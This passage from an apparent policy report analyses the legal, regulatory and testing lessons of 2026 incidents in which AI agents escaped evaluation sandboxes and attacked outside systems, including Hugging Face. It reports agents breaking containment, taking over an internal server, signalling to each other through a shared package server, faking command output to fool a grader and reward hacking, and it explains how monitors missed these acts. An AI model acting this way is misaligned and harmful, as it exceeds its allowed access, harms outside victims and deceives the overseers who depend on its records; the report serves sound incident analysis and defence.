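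| (a)(5)(A) | Sending a program or command that does damage | Knowing transmission and intentional damage | 10 years if it causes a listed harm, such as $5,000 in losses; otherwise 1 |
| (a)(5)(B) | Getting in and doing damage | Intentional access; recklessness about the damage | 5 years if it causes a listed harm; otherwise 1 |
| (a)(5)(C) | Getting in and causing damage and loss | Intentional access; none for the damage | 1 year |

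Damage means any impairment of the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems, so an agent does damage if it alters a server but probably not if it only reads a file. But every offence in the table requires that someone knowingly or intentionally gained access, or intended to do damage, so carelessness about a sandbox is not enough for any of them.

The Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* guidance, last updated in May 2022, also bars federal prosecutors from charging anyone with unauthorised access unless the defendant knew the facts that made it unauthorised. Prosecutors can prove that knowledge with technical barriers the defendant met, warnings the defendant received or the defendant's own statements. The Hugging Face transcripts contain many statements of this kind, including a remark that the user had not authorised an attack on Hugging Face. But they came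 from AI agents, and no OpenAI employee is known to have read them during the attack.

Under the policy, prosecutors should also decline to charge people for good-faith security research. This means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm. OpenAI could not easily rely on this exception, because the agents entered Hugging Face's computers to look for information about a test.

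### The Act's civil claim

Victims can also sue under the CFAA. They must show one of several listed harms, and the easiest to prove is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. Hugging Face's bill for forensic specialists would be enough on its own, since the Act counts the cost of responding to an intrusion, assessing the damage and restoring systems. The economic-loss rule may prevent a victim from recovering these costs in negligence. A CFAA claim would be especially valuable to a company whose data an agent had read but not altered.

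The victim must still prove that the defendant violated the Act, including the required state of mind. A civil court need only find this more likely than not, while a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Act also bars civil claims for the negligent design of software, which would probably rule out a claim that OpenAI had trained its model badly or built an insecure sandbox. Hugging Face has two years to sue, until July 2028.

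### Why lawyers doubt a prosecution

Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, does not think a criminal case would be likely to succeed. He told AFP, in an article on eNCA's site, that the company or individual "would have to be at least reckless", which he explained as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and building or prompting the system anyway.

Calo's definition of recklessness is demanding. American criminal codes more often define it as consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and they treat near-certainty as a form of knowledge. A company that thought a breach had a one-in-ten chance of happening could be reckless under the usual definition but not under Calo's. His conclusion about the CFAA holds under either definition, because recklessness about getting in is not enough for any of the offences above.

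Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer-crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". He was also unsure that an amendment would help, since such laws are supposed to be neutral between technologies. A prosecutor could try arguing that the agent itself had the required intent. Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah pointed out that courts have never had to deal with intent in anything that isn't human, and he doubted they were ready to.

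### Ballard Spahr's recklessness theory

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argues that a prosecutor or victim could use (a)(5)(B), the offence that mentions recklessness, against an AI company. The lawyers think OpenAI's conduct could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk, because OpenAI had told a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, deliberately disabled its safeguards and left it a restricted route to the internet.

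Recklessness in (a)(5)(B) applies to the damage, but the access must be intentional. A hacker who breaks into a hospital's computers to look around and carelessly crashes them fits the offence well. An engineer who carelessly lets an agent break in does not, because the engineer never meant to get in.

Cohen and colleagues rely on two court decisions that do not fully close this gap. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread across university, government and military computers and done far more damage than he had planned. The court held that the crime required him to intend the access but not the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), the court let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had allegedly damaged a customer's car. Both defendants had meant to reach other people's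 machines, whereas OpenAI's staff meant their agents to stay in a sandbox, even if they built it badly.

*Morris* still helps prosecutors rebut the argument that a program's autonomy alone protects its author, because Morris did not pick each computer himself or direct his program once it was running. A developer that told its agents to attack any outside system they could find could not escape conviction by saying that the agents had chosen the victims.

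The lawyers also point to Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which directs the attorney general to prioritise CFAA enforcement against people who use AI to gain illegal access. The order may make prosecutors more willing to investigate, but it cannot remove the CFAA's intent requirement, which Congress set by statute.

They advise companies to record each decision to weaken a model's safeguards, who approved it and what containment the company relied on, because a documented risk analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness. Such a record can also support the charge, since recklessness requires awareness of the risk, and a memo describing the danger before somebody approves the test is good evidence of awareness.

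### What employees knew

A prosecutor might instead try to build a case by combining what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeals court let a jury do this after a bank failed to report large cash transactions. Knowledge of the agents' earlier misconduct was similarly scattered among OpenAI's teams. But other courts have been reluctant to use this method to create an intent that no single employee had. It makes little sense to say that several employees each held part of a plan to hack Hugging Face, the way they might each know some of the facts.

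Wilful blindness might also establish the required mental state. The Supreme Court described it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it. The absence of reasoning monitors from OpenAI's tests would count as wilful blindness only if someone had left them off to avoid knowing what the agents were doing, and there is no public evidence of that motive.

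The nonprofit LASST uses this idea in its lawsuit, which, according to Constantin, alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. That law's main offences require knowing access, so LASST accuses OpenAI employees or officers of actual knowledge or wilful blindness. AB 316 does not satisfy the law's knowledge requirement.

In the state's separate complaint, the California Attorney General alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing outsiders' resources. Missing a sign is careless, but ignoring it implies that somebody had understood it. An employee who knew that agents were using outsiders' systems without permission and let them continue would be in a much worse position under criminal law than one who had missed the signs.

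### Carrying on after a warning

OpenAI's restart of its tests on 7 July is probably the best evidence of negligence against it, but weaker evidence of a crime. Responders knew that agents had taken over a server inside OpenAI's own network, which made an attack on outsiders more likely, but they are not known to have learned of any intrusion into someone else's systems. The attack on Hugging Face was already over by the time the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

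If a responder had instead seen the attack on 11 July and left the agents running overnight to finish the test, the company would have known the facts that made the access unauthorised and chosen to let it continue. Its lawyers could argue that failing to stop an intrusion is not the same as committing one, but courts sometimes punish a failure to act when the defendant created the danger. In the English case *R v Miller* (1983), the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a man who fell asleep while smoking, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room.

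A developer that did not know its test was connected to the internet is much safer from prosecution. Anthropic believed its models had no internet access, so it could not have intended them to attack anyone over the internet. It stopped its hacking tests on the day it saw signs of trouble, so it did not knowingly continue them either. The same reasoning applies to Irregular, unless someone there knew that models were attacking outsiders. Failing to check a connection may be negligent, but it is not a crime under the CFAA.

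Ignorance will be a weaker excuse from now on. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company could say it did not know its models might do this. Anthropic's runs led to three incidents. If a developer repeated the same series of runs with the connection still open, and incidents occurred independently at the same rate, the chance of at least one would be about 95%, which is close to Calo's substantial certainty.

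Even so, expecting some harm is different from intending it. A large delivery company can be almost certain that its drivers will hit somebody this year, but it does not intend the collisions. Kajunju's argument is strongest against a developer that has seen a particular fault lead to attacks and runs the same test again without fixing the fault.

### What law enforcement has done

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. The FBI learned of the attack before OpenAI noticed it, according to Reuters' *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, the FBI declined to comment to Combs.

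The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear at the time whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the company strongly believed there was "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. A federal prosecutor can still bring charges without the victim's agreement, and under (a)(2) would have to prove that the intrusion was intentional but not that it was malicious.

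No federal charges appear to have been filed by early December 2026, but the matter may still be open. The FBI rarely announces its investigations, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring a federal charge.

State officials have moved faster. Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve its records (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). Alabama then opened an investigation, and Delaware served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). California has filed a civil suit to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Internal messages that the states obtain could still matter to a prosecutor, because they would show what employees knew and when.

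### The Computer Misuse Act 1990

British law has a similar gap. The basic hacking offence, in section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, requires a person to intend to secure access and to know that the access is unauthorised. In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that OpenAI's conduct would qualify. It adds that the Act is harder to apply if the real complaint is that a company was negligent or reckless in how it designed, contained or deployed a system.

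Recklessness does appear elsewhere in the Act. Section 3 covers unauthorised acts that recklessly impair a computer, and section 3ZA covers those that recklessly cause or risk serious damage. But both sections require the person to know that the act is unauthorised, so they raise much the same difficulty as (a)(5)(B) of the American law.

The closest British example is AISI's test. AISI allowed the agents to download tools, which is not the same as intending them to attack an open-source project, and staff stopped the runs soon after the alarm.

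### Should reckless release be a crime?

Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real-world cyber harm. One argument for such an offence is that existing law can favour companies that monitor their agents less. If a company's monitors detect an intrusion, a prosecutor can use the fact that the company knew about it, whereas a company without monitors can truthfully say it did not know. An offence based on recklessness would instead depend on the risks the company knew about when it started the test.

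Supporters could also argue that lawsuits do not deter developers enough. Hugging Face decided not to sue, and a rich developer can treat damages as a business expense, but insurance cannot keep an executive out of prison. Britain already punishes some dangerous conduct without proof of intent. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, an employer commits an offence if it fails to do what is reasonably practicable to protect outsiders from risks to their safety, even if nobody is injured.

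However, people should be able to know in advance what the criminal law forbids, and the field has no settled standard for containing a hacking agent. The offence might also catch security specialists who publish tools for testing defences. Mishcon de Reya already worries that existing laws may not distinguish defensive from offensive access, and that defenders cannot rely on prosecutors not to charge them. If the law exempted defenders, attackers could pose as defenders to use the exemption.

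A criminal offence would probably discourage disclosure more than civil liability does, because staff who searched old test records, as Anthropic's did, might find evidence that could send them to prison. Legislators could reduce this problem by allowing lighter penalties for companies that report promptly, but that would not help an engineer whom the company chose to blame.

The case for punishing recklessness is much stronger than the case for punishing negligence. A negligence offence would cover the misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular over an open connection, which can be dealt with through compensation and repairs. A recklessness offence would target decisions more like OpenAI's restart on 7 July. Even then, a jury might acquit, because staff had rebuilt the server and blocked the known route, and may have believed this was enough. The word "release" would also need changing,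 because the developers in these cases were running tests and did not let the agents out on purpose.

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes instead that courts ask whether the AI had the necessary intent and, if so, treat the company as though it had acted itself, even in criminal cases. OpenAI would then be liable for its agents' attack, because the agents wrote that it was unauthorised. Anthropic might not be liable, because Mythos 5 thought its surroundings were staged, even though Anthropic's own instructions had contributed to that mistake. Courts could also convict a company whose staff had taken every reasonable precaution. Holding such a company liable is easier to justify when the aim is compensation than when it is punishment.

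## What careful testing requires

Most of the precautions that could have stopped the agents in 2026 came from ordinary computer security, and some were decades old. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder advised designers to give each program only the access it needs and to share as little machinery as possible between users, since anything shared can carry information between them. OpenAI gave agents on unrelated tasks the same package server, and the agents used it as a message board.

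### Old rules and new ones

Some guidance specific to AI was also available before July. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published early best practices for safety evaluations in 2024 and a paper on incident reporting and response on 12 May 2026. On 1 May, six cybersecurity agencies from five countries issued a guide to adopting AI agents carefully, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents two weeks later, but the agency published its findings only in November, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) NIST still lists an update to its main guideline on responding to cyber incidents as future work.

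The most detailed US guidance on these tests, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), came out in October, after the breaches. NIST wrote it with the National Security Agency and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. It sets out ten voluntary practices. The agencies treat limited access, defence in depth and careful handling of credentials as established. They consider agents' unpredictable behaviour and ability to act on their own to be new, so operators should expect agents to find and exploit setup mistakes often.

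Each rule's publication date matters, because it would be unfair to judge a test conducted in June by a rule first published in October.

| Practice | Failure it prevents | Evidence that someone did it | Old or new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check isolation before each run | An open connection that nobody knows about | Dated results of attempts to reach the internet from inside | Old |
| Separate credentials | One stolen login opens many systems | A list of logins with their owners and expiry dates | Old |
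| Independent safeguards | One fault disables everything | A map of what each safeguard depends on, and tests with one switched off | Old |
| Live monitoring | An attack continues unnoticed | Alert logs, and results of planted test alarms | Old for networks, new for a model's reasoning |
| Authority to halt | Staff see trouble but wait for permission | A duty roster and timings from drills | Old |
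| Solvable tasks | Agents look for forbidden routes | A working solution for each task | New as a safety measure |
| Stated scope | Agents treat outsiders as targets | The exact instructions, kept with the record of the run | Old for human testers, new for models |
| Vendor checks | Each company assumes the other closed the connection | A written division of duties, and the client's own test results | Old |
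| Quick notice to victims | Victims keep using stolen credentials | Times of discovery and of each contact | Old |

### Isolation and credentials

Anthropic now requires outside evaluators to run hacking tests with no internet access by default. The only connection allowed is to the model itself, and evaluators must verify this before every evaluation. Repeating the check is sensible because, as OpenAI notes, several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks can open a gap. A check from months earlier is therefore weak evidence that a test is isolated now.

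Anthropic also wants evaluators to have the model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox before the real test. The model first examines the configuration and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise the trial closely. It has no internet access and ideally runs inside a second sandbox. If the model doesn't escape, the trial shows only that this model failed to get out in the time it had. A later test with thousands of agents allows many more attempts, so Anthropic recommends running these trials at length.

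In August 2026, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency added controls on the credentials that software uses (ASD, 2026). Each program should have its own credential, preferably a short-lived one, and should not share it with other programs or use it for both testing and live systems. Separate credentials let responders cut off one agent without stopping the rest, which was not possible with OpenAI's agents because they shared a login. A credential that expires after an hour is useless to an agent that finds it the next day.

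### Why safeguards must be independent

Anthropic admits that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. OpenAI had more layers, but several of them depended on the package server.

Suppose a test has three safeguards, and each fails once in 100 runs. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100 of runs, or one in a million. If all three depend on one shared service and fail only when it fails, they fail together once in 100 runs, which is 10,000 times as often.

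Real systems usually fall between these extremes. Nuclear engineers account for this by assuming that a certain share of failures has a common cause. The table applies that method to a series as long as the one Anthropic reviewed in July.

| Cause of the failures | How often all three fail together | Expected number in 141,006 runs |
|---|---|---|
| All separate | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.14 |
| One-tenth from a shared service | About 1 in 1,000 | About 141 |
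| All from a shared service | 1 in 100 | About 1,410 |

Even a small overlap between safeguards removes most of the benefit of having several, so an engineer who wants to add a fourth should first check what the existing three have in common.

The calculation treats failures as chance events, but an agent may search for a weakness and share what it finds with other agents. A safeguard that used to fail once in 100 runs may then fail in nearly all of them. This is a reason to stop agents from communicating across runs. The US agencies recommend using infrastructure only once where possible and limiting agents to the channels the operator intended.

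OpenAI says it now requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines, which are simulated computers isolated from the machine that hosts them. Two independent layers of network controls surround these workloads, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundaries. By 23 October, the company had also introduced offline environments for training and evaluating its most advanced models, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. These changes address the weakness behind the Hugging Face breach. In August, OpenAI also listed several other tools under "Changes made" although it was still developing them.

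### Monitoring that can interrupt a test

Anthropic has built a classifier that watches for agents trying to escape a test or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks such actions before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI has also introduced live monitoring. It paused its riskiest hacking tests after its July incident and resumed most evaluations around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

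METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is so much data. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports this and notes that the US guidance warns against relying on AI monitors alone.

AISI wrote in its *Technical primer* (2026) on 2 December that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits poorly understood. Anthropic's own trials support this warning. Its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour seen in its incidents. But Anthropic reported in September that a separate set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The model and its monitor failed for the same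 reason, so they were not independent safeguards. A simple rule that blocks all outgoing traffic avoids this problem because it works the same way whether or not the environment appears simulated.

False alarms are another difficulty. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's July review attacked real systems. Suppose a monitor had caught all six but also flagged 1% of the harmless runs. Staff would have had to review about 1,410 false alarms, or 235 for every real attack, which would have taken about 700 hours at half an hour each. Good isolation makes monitoring much easier because any outside traffic is unexpected and worth investigating, whereas in a connected test the monitor has to judge the purpose of each connection.

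### Who can stop a run, and who can restart it

OpenAI now expects the responsible teams to pause an activity if its monitors page them and they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before this change, on 27 June, staff let a run continue because they saw no need to stop it. If OpenAI had applied the new rule to the alert of 19 July, responders would have paused the tests about five hours sooner. The company is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

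A 30-minute limit works only if staff can find and stop every affected agent in time. *Securing AI testing environments*, which ASD published on 12 November, therefore advises organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures.

According to Johnson, the US guidance calls for executives to be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after hearing the risks. Their involvement makes more sense for restarts than for pauses. An unnecessary pause wastes some time and computing power, but an unnecessary delay in pausing can do far more harm to an outsider, so the person on call should be able to stop a run without asking anyone. A restart is rarely as urgent, and an executive's signature would show who accepted the risk.

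The US agencies' definitions would also have made OpenAI's restart on 7 July harder to treat as routine. The agencies count significant actions that agents take without instruction as an incident if they compromise the operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. The takeover of the package server fits that definition. After such an incident, the agencies advise verifying and strengthening containment before resuming. OpenAI did strengthen the server, but agents got out through it again within a day or so, which suggests that OpenAI had not verified containment well enough.

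### Broken tasks

Anthropic asks evaluators to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, and AISI has promised similar checks. The best evidence that a challenge is solvable is a solution that has already worked in the same environment.

This rule has a drawback for a test like ExploitGym, because some of its tasks may be possible even though nobody has solved them yet. If the evaluators removed all such tasks, they could no longer use the test to show that a model had surpassed the test's designers. They could instead keep these tasks, warn agents that some may have no solution, and accept a well-supported report of failure as a valid answer.

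Broken tasks may do more lasting damage in training than in a test. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. OpenAI had found that its training rewarded cheating but reported no such comparison, so Anthropic's experiment strengthens the case that these rewards can cause misconduct. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary training, however, because developers normally mix flawed environments with sound ones.

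Anthropic was worried about this problem before the breaches. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, during which it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in use. A useful record should therefore show who dismissed each warning and why.

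### What the instructions should say

Penetration testers have long worked under written rules of engagement, which list the permitted targets and methods. NIST published a template for these rules in 2008. Giving an agent the same information is an obvious step, but AISI had not thought it clearly necessary to tell its agents to keep away from real people, because the agents' developers had trained them to behave well.

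Anthropic now advises evaluators to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". The instruction still applies if someone has left the connection open by mistake, whereas the claim becomes false and may lead the model to treat the real internet as a simulation.

Anthropic has some evidence that this kind of information matters. When it reran parts of the Opus 4.7 attack with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Mythos 5 was harder to deter. Clearer signs that the environment was real hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Clear instructions take little effort and are worth giving, but these results support ASD's warning against relying on prompts alone.

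### Checking outside vendors

Three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach, ASD (2026) advised organisations using AI agents to validate outside tools before deploying them. This is an old rule of supply-chain security, but even a company working hard on security can overlook it, as Anthropic did. In April, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It later acknowledged that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

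The danger came from what the agent could do outside the test environment. The oversight is understandable, because an environment full of fictional data seems to contain nothing worth protecting.

Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to its new rules, and says it follows the same rules internally. A commitment is weaker evidence than a test result, so Anthropic should also check the connections itself. Irregular plans a white paper on running such evaluations securely. AISI explains in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it is working with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but does not seek to impose requirements.

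### Telling the victims

Anthropic began contacting the first victims three days after it found the incidents, but finding them took much longer. It discovered the fourth incident, which dates from January 2026, only in August because its first search had missed some of the records. Those systems may have been at risk for about seven months before anyone could warn the victim.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records. A first scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no further incidents of similar or greater severity. A duty to notify victims quickly achieves little unless the developer also looks for victims, because the delay is usually measured from discovery.

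The US agencies advise developers to coordinate with those affected by an incident and to create channels for outsiders to report one. But Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. Following it is voluntary, so victims cannot rely on being notified.

### Blameless reviews

After an incident, a company needs its staff to say what they saw and did, which they are less likely to do if they expect punishment. Blameless postmortems, which Google engineers helped popularise in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), address this by having reviewers assume that people acted reasonably on the information they had. If OpenAI reviewed the advice of 27 June in this way, it would ask why scanning the company's network had looked acceptable, what the alert had left out and what rule the on-call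 staff were supposed to follow. Reviewers looking for someone to blame might stop once they had found the person who gave the advice.

Anthropic extended the idea to its dealings with Irregular when it promised to approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. This helps because two companies that share responsibility for a connection may each wait for the other to check it. If both act as though the job were theirs, both will check it. Anthropic's later rules for evaluators suggest that it meant what it promised.

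A blameless review is supposed to protect individual engineers, and companies have a weaker claim to that protection. An engineer usually has little control over deadlines, staffing or the design of a system. The company controls all of them. It would also have less reason to prevent accidents if it never had to answer for one.

Aviation shows that blameless review and accountability can coexist. Under international rules, accident investigators work to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, a person suing for damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident report as evidence, but can prove the facts in other ways. Pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator will usually waive the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, though not if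 it involved a crime or an accident. European law similarly protects honest mistakes but not gross negligence or wilful violations.

The 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, which killed 71 people, shows both processes. A single air traffic controller had been handling two workstations at night while colleagues rested and technicians worked on the equipment. German investigators found that managers at the Swiss company Skyguide had tolerated this arrangement for years. In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four of the company's managers over the deaths. Looking beyond the controller's mistake helped identify the more senior people who had accepted the risk.

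An AI developer could follow the same pattern by not punishing on-call staff for an honest misjudgement while still recording who approved a restart and what that person knew. The two aims conflict when the blameless review is the only review, because a company that investigates itself can use the language of learning to avoid awkward questions about its executives. A candid internal review may also become evidence in a lawsuit, and it lacks the protection that American law gives to the safety board's reports.

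### The price of isolation

Stricter tests can reveal less about a model, as The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* points out. This is a drawback of the completely disconnected test networks that some people have called for. Real attackers download tools, look up documentation and open accounts. If an agent fails only because it cannot do these things, the developer may underestimate it and release it with weak safeguards. The public would then face more danger from the released model, even though the test itself was safer.

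Evaluators can avoid much of this loss by installing common tools in advance or allowing connections only to a short list of approved sites. OpenAI lets high-risk workloads use a service that supplies stored copies of web pages, but gives them no direct or indirect route to the live internet. When tests of unreleased models need a connection, Anthropic and the evaluator decide together whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that leaves the permitted scope. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access, which used to be the default in its hacking exercises.

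The number of connected runs also matters, because people could realistically watch a dozen runs in full, each as long as those in Anthropic's incidents, but not 141,006. An evaluator could do most of its testing offline and use a few closely supervised connected runs to estimate how much the isolation had lowered the scores.

More realistic imitations may make it harder for a model to notice when it has left the test. One of Anthropic's models spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real, and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. That conclusion will become more reasonable as imitations improve, and evaluators will have less reason to expect a model to recognize the real internet.

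## Regulators, disclosure rules and outside investigations

The companies involved in the 2026 breaches have mostly decided for themselves what to tell the public. A regulator could demand a fuller account only if its rules covered the breaches. In California, the main obstacle is that developers don't have to report anything until a certain amount of harm has occurred. In Europe, it is an exemption for research, which matters because an unreleased model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face.

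### What California requires developers to report

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that train "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

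- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and a person is hurt or killed as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this injures or kills someone.
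- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour do not count.

In July, the San Francisco broadcaster KQED reported in *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* that OpenAI did not have to report its breach. KQED said the law covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Both claims are too broad. The fourth kind of incident the law covers requires no injury, and the exclusion applies only to evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's evaluation, ExploitGym, was designed to measure how well models exploit software flaws.

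When KQED published its article, little was known about deception in the OpenAI case. Wijk and colleagues later estimated that agents had faked the output of commands in at least 7% of the transcripts. OpenAI could argue that these were small experiments, aimed at an automated grader rather than at OpenAI's controls, and that they did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The state could answer that a falsified record undermines monitoring whoever the agent meant to fool, and that hundreds of agents were attacking another company at the time. OpenAI's duty to report the breach is therefore debatable. The Anthropic, Google and Meta incidents fall more clearly outside the law, because nobody was hurt and there is no public evidence that the models deceived their developers.

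Legislators chose this high threshold. A California State Assembly analysis lists an amendment to SB 53 that limited some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told KQED that he still considers it strong. In September, he and legislators from New York and Illinois asked AI companies to set up an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

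### What SB 53 does for unreleased models

SB 53 applies to unreleased models. Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers the catastrophic risks of using models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

A large developer must also follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This duty may be more useful against a careless test than the reporting rule. If a company promised a precaution in its framework and its staff left it out, the state could act even if nobody was injured. However, a company can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising fewer precautions in its framework.

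Even when a developer has to report an incident, the public may not find out. The reports are exempt from California's public-records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, aggregated information, once a year from January 2027. KQED contrasts this with the state's rule that hacked companies must disclose data breaches. If OpenAI's agents had stolen Californians' personal details, Hugging Face might have had to announce the theft, while OpenAI could have reported it confidentially, or perhaps not reported it at all.

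The law also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they contact the attorney general or a federal authority. They must reasonably believe that the company has violated the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Some insiders had been thinking about this danger for years. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that the job there included considering what would happen when models could "reward-hack their way through the infrastructure". But a responder who found agents in control of a package server might not have seen it as a catastrophic risk, and so might not have known whether the law protected them.

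### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*.

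The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Hacking a company does not clearly qualify unless the intruder damages property or takes personal data. The Act's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025, specifically covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a company's model and asks the company to report them within five days.

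A Chinese legal analysis, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), explains why these duties may not have applied to the tests. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and its definition of a provider refers to placing a model on the market. On this reading, a company could train and test a dangerous model for years without having to report to the Commission, as long as it did not release the model.

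Other parts of the Act, however, suggest that the Commission has some oversight of what happens before a model's release. Article 55 requires companies to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. A developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold for systemic risk, which can happen long before release.

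The Act also states that its exclusion for research and testing does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The phrase refers to planned trials outside a laboratory or simulation, so it is a poor fit for an unintended breach by agents that reached the real internet during a test.

The answer may differ between the two models. OpenAI told the outside investigators that it never intended the research model behind most of the attack for production, so the case for exempting that model is stronger. It has released the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and a company would find it harder to argue that its duties for a model already on the market disappear whenever it tests that model.

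Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had said in June that the Act already covered AI agents and needed no update, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026). That is plausible for agents on sale, but it does not settle whether the Act covers agents still being tested.

### The Commission's inquiries

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require access to them. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests on 24 August. Huxiu puts the number of recipients at more than 30, including Google.

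OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent requests about the summer's breaches, according to a Euronews report of 14 October cited in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's wider round of requests covers security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On security, the Commission asks whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

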